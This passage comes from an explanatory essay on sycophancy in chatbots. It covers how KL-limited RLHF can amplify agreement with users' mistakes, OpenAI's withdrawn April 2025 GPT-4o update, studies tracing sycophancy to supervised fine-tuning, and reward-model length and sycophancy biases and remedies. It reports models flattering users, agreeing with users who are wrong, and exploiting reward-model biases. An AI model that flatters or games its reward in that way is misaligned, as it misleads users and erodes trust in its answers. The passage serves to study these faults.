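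average reward − (1/*β*) × (distance from the original chatbot),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger *β* means a looser limit. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose the original chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point higher than every answer that corrects the mistake. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% with *β* = 1, and to 83% with *β* = 3. If the original chatbot never agreed with the mistake, the rate would stay at zero, because zero times any number is zero. The limit therefore protects well against answers that the original chatbot would almost never give, but much less well against a fault it already has.

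More generally, the change in the rate of agreement has the same sign as the covariance between agreement and e^(*βr*) among the original chatbot's answers. When *β* is small, sycophancy increases if agreeable answers score higher on average. When *β* is large, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In that case, a reward model's average behaviour is a poor guide to what training will produce, just as an image classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what a search for its highest-scoring image would find.

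Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the people who label the data. They argue that optimization can amplify a preference for agreement but can't create one, and that a model that learns from people's preferences will reflect them. This explanation is right for a reward model that learns the labels accurately, but it doesn't cover features such as jargon, where Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models exaggerated a weak pattern in the labels.

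### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The model had done well on the company's standard tests, and most results from a small user trial were positive, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided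 to trust the users' reactions.

This looks more like a fault in the labels than a shortcut. Users in the trial liked the updated model, so it had probably learned something that really does earn approval. The software developer Willison quotes an earlier statement in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time, not whether the answer helped them. The case therefore supports the claim about goals, on a small scale. OpenAI valued approval mainly as a sign that its model was useful, but giving approval more weight made the model worse.

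The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report the effect of each. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it had deployed a model with "different goals than they want for it", but the episode shows only that the model's answers changed, not that it had acquired a goal. The quick withdrawal also fits Barnett and colleagues' argument that developers can observe and correct problems, although OpenAI needed the public release to recognize how serious this one was.

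### Sycophancy before preference training

Reward models may not be the main source of sycophancy in chatbots. Before RLHF, developers usually train a language model to imitate written examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

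In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. They report that giving up a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent before supervised fine-tuning and present in every version after it. Yang and colleagues had measured high rates of a similar behaviour even in models trained only to predict text. The studies disagree about when sycophancy first appears, perhaps because they test for it differently, but both find it before any preference training.

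This weakens sycophancy as evidence about reward models in particular. If a chatbot learned to agree by imitating agreeable examples, we can explain its sycophancy without supposing that a reward model failed to capture what people wanted. But Sharma and colleagues point out that later training with a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, and they did not see this happen in the training of Claude 2.

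### Recent reward models and remedies

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model and four recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models rank good answers above bad ones. All five were biased by length, but not in the same direction. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem, the older model chose the correct answer much more often when the researchers padded that answer. Several recent models chose the correct answer less often when it was long, because their makers had tried to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

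Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that represents length. They then replaced the activity *h* for each answer with

*h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*,

which removes the part of it that lies along *p*. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on the benchmark changed only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced a bias against answers that express doubt. All five models had preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a note of uncertainty.

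The method didn't work for sycophancy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers used only questions for which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
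| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Even the best of these models agreed with a mistaken user about a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise answer. The two Skywork-Qwen models had the same kind of reward training but started from language models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger one did better in both columns, as people who attribute these errors to small model size would expect. These are all open models with at most 8 billion weights, so the figures may not describe the reward models that leading companies use.

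Removing a direction for agreement either made the models agree less with both correct and incorrect users or had other drawbacks. This is understandable, since a user's opinion is often good evidence about the answer. The study had no human raters for comparison, so it can't establish whether these reward models exaggerate people's preference for agreement or reproduce it. Exaggerating it would be a shortcut, while reproducing it would be a fault in the labels. In either case, the reward model had the information to avoid the error.

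Correcting one bias can affect another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training a chatbot to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also made it more sycophantic, and training it to exploit the preference for sycophancy made its answers longer.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a remedy that builds the developers' intentions into the reward model. Its reward model adds up scores for a list of named behaviours, with weights fitted to the judgements of Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma was instructed to follow written principles that discourage sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Gemma may have favoured sycophancy despite its instructions, which would be a fault in the labels, or sycophantic answers may have had some other quality that raised Gemma's ratings. The researchers then required undesirable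 behaviours to have weights of zero or less. This made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions, whatever the labels had rewarded, but it only worked because sycophancy was already on the list.
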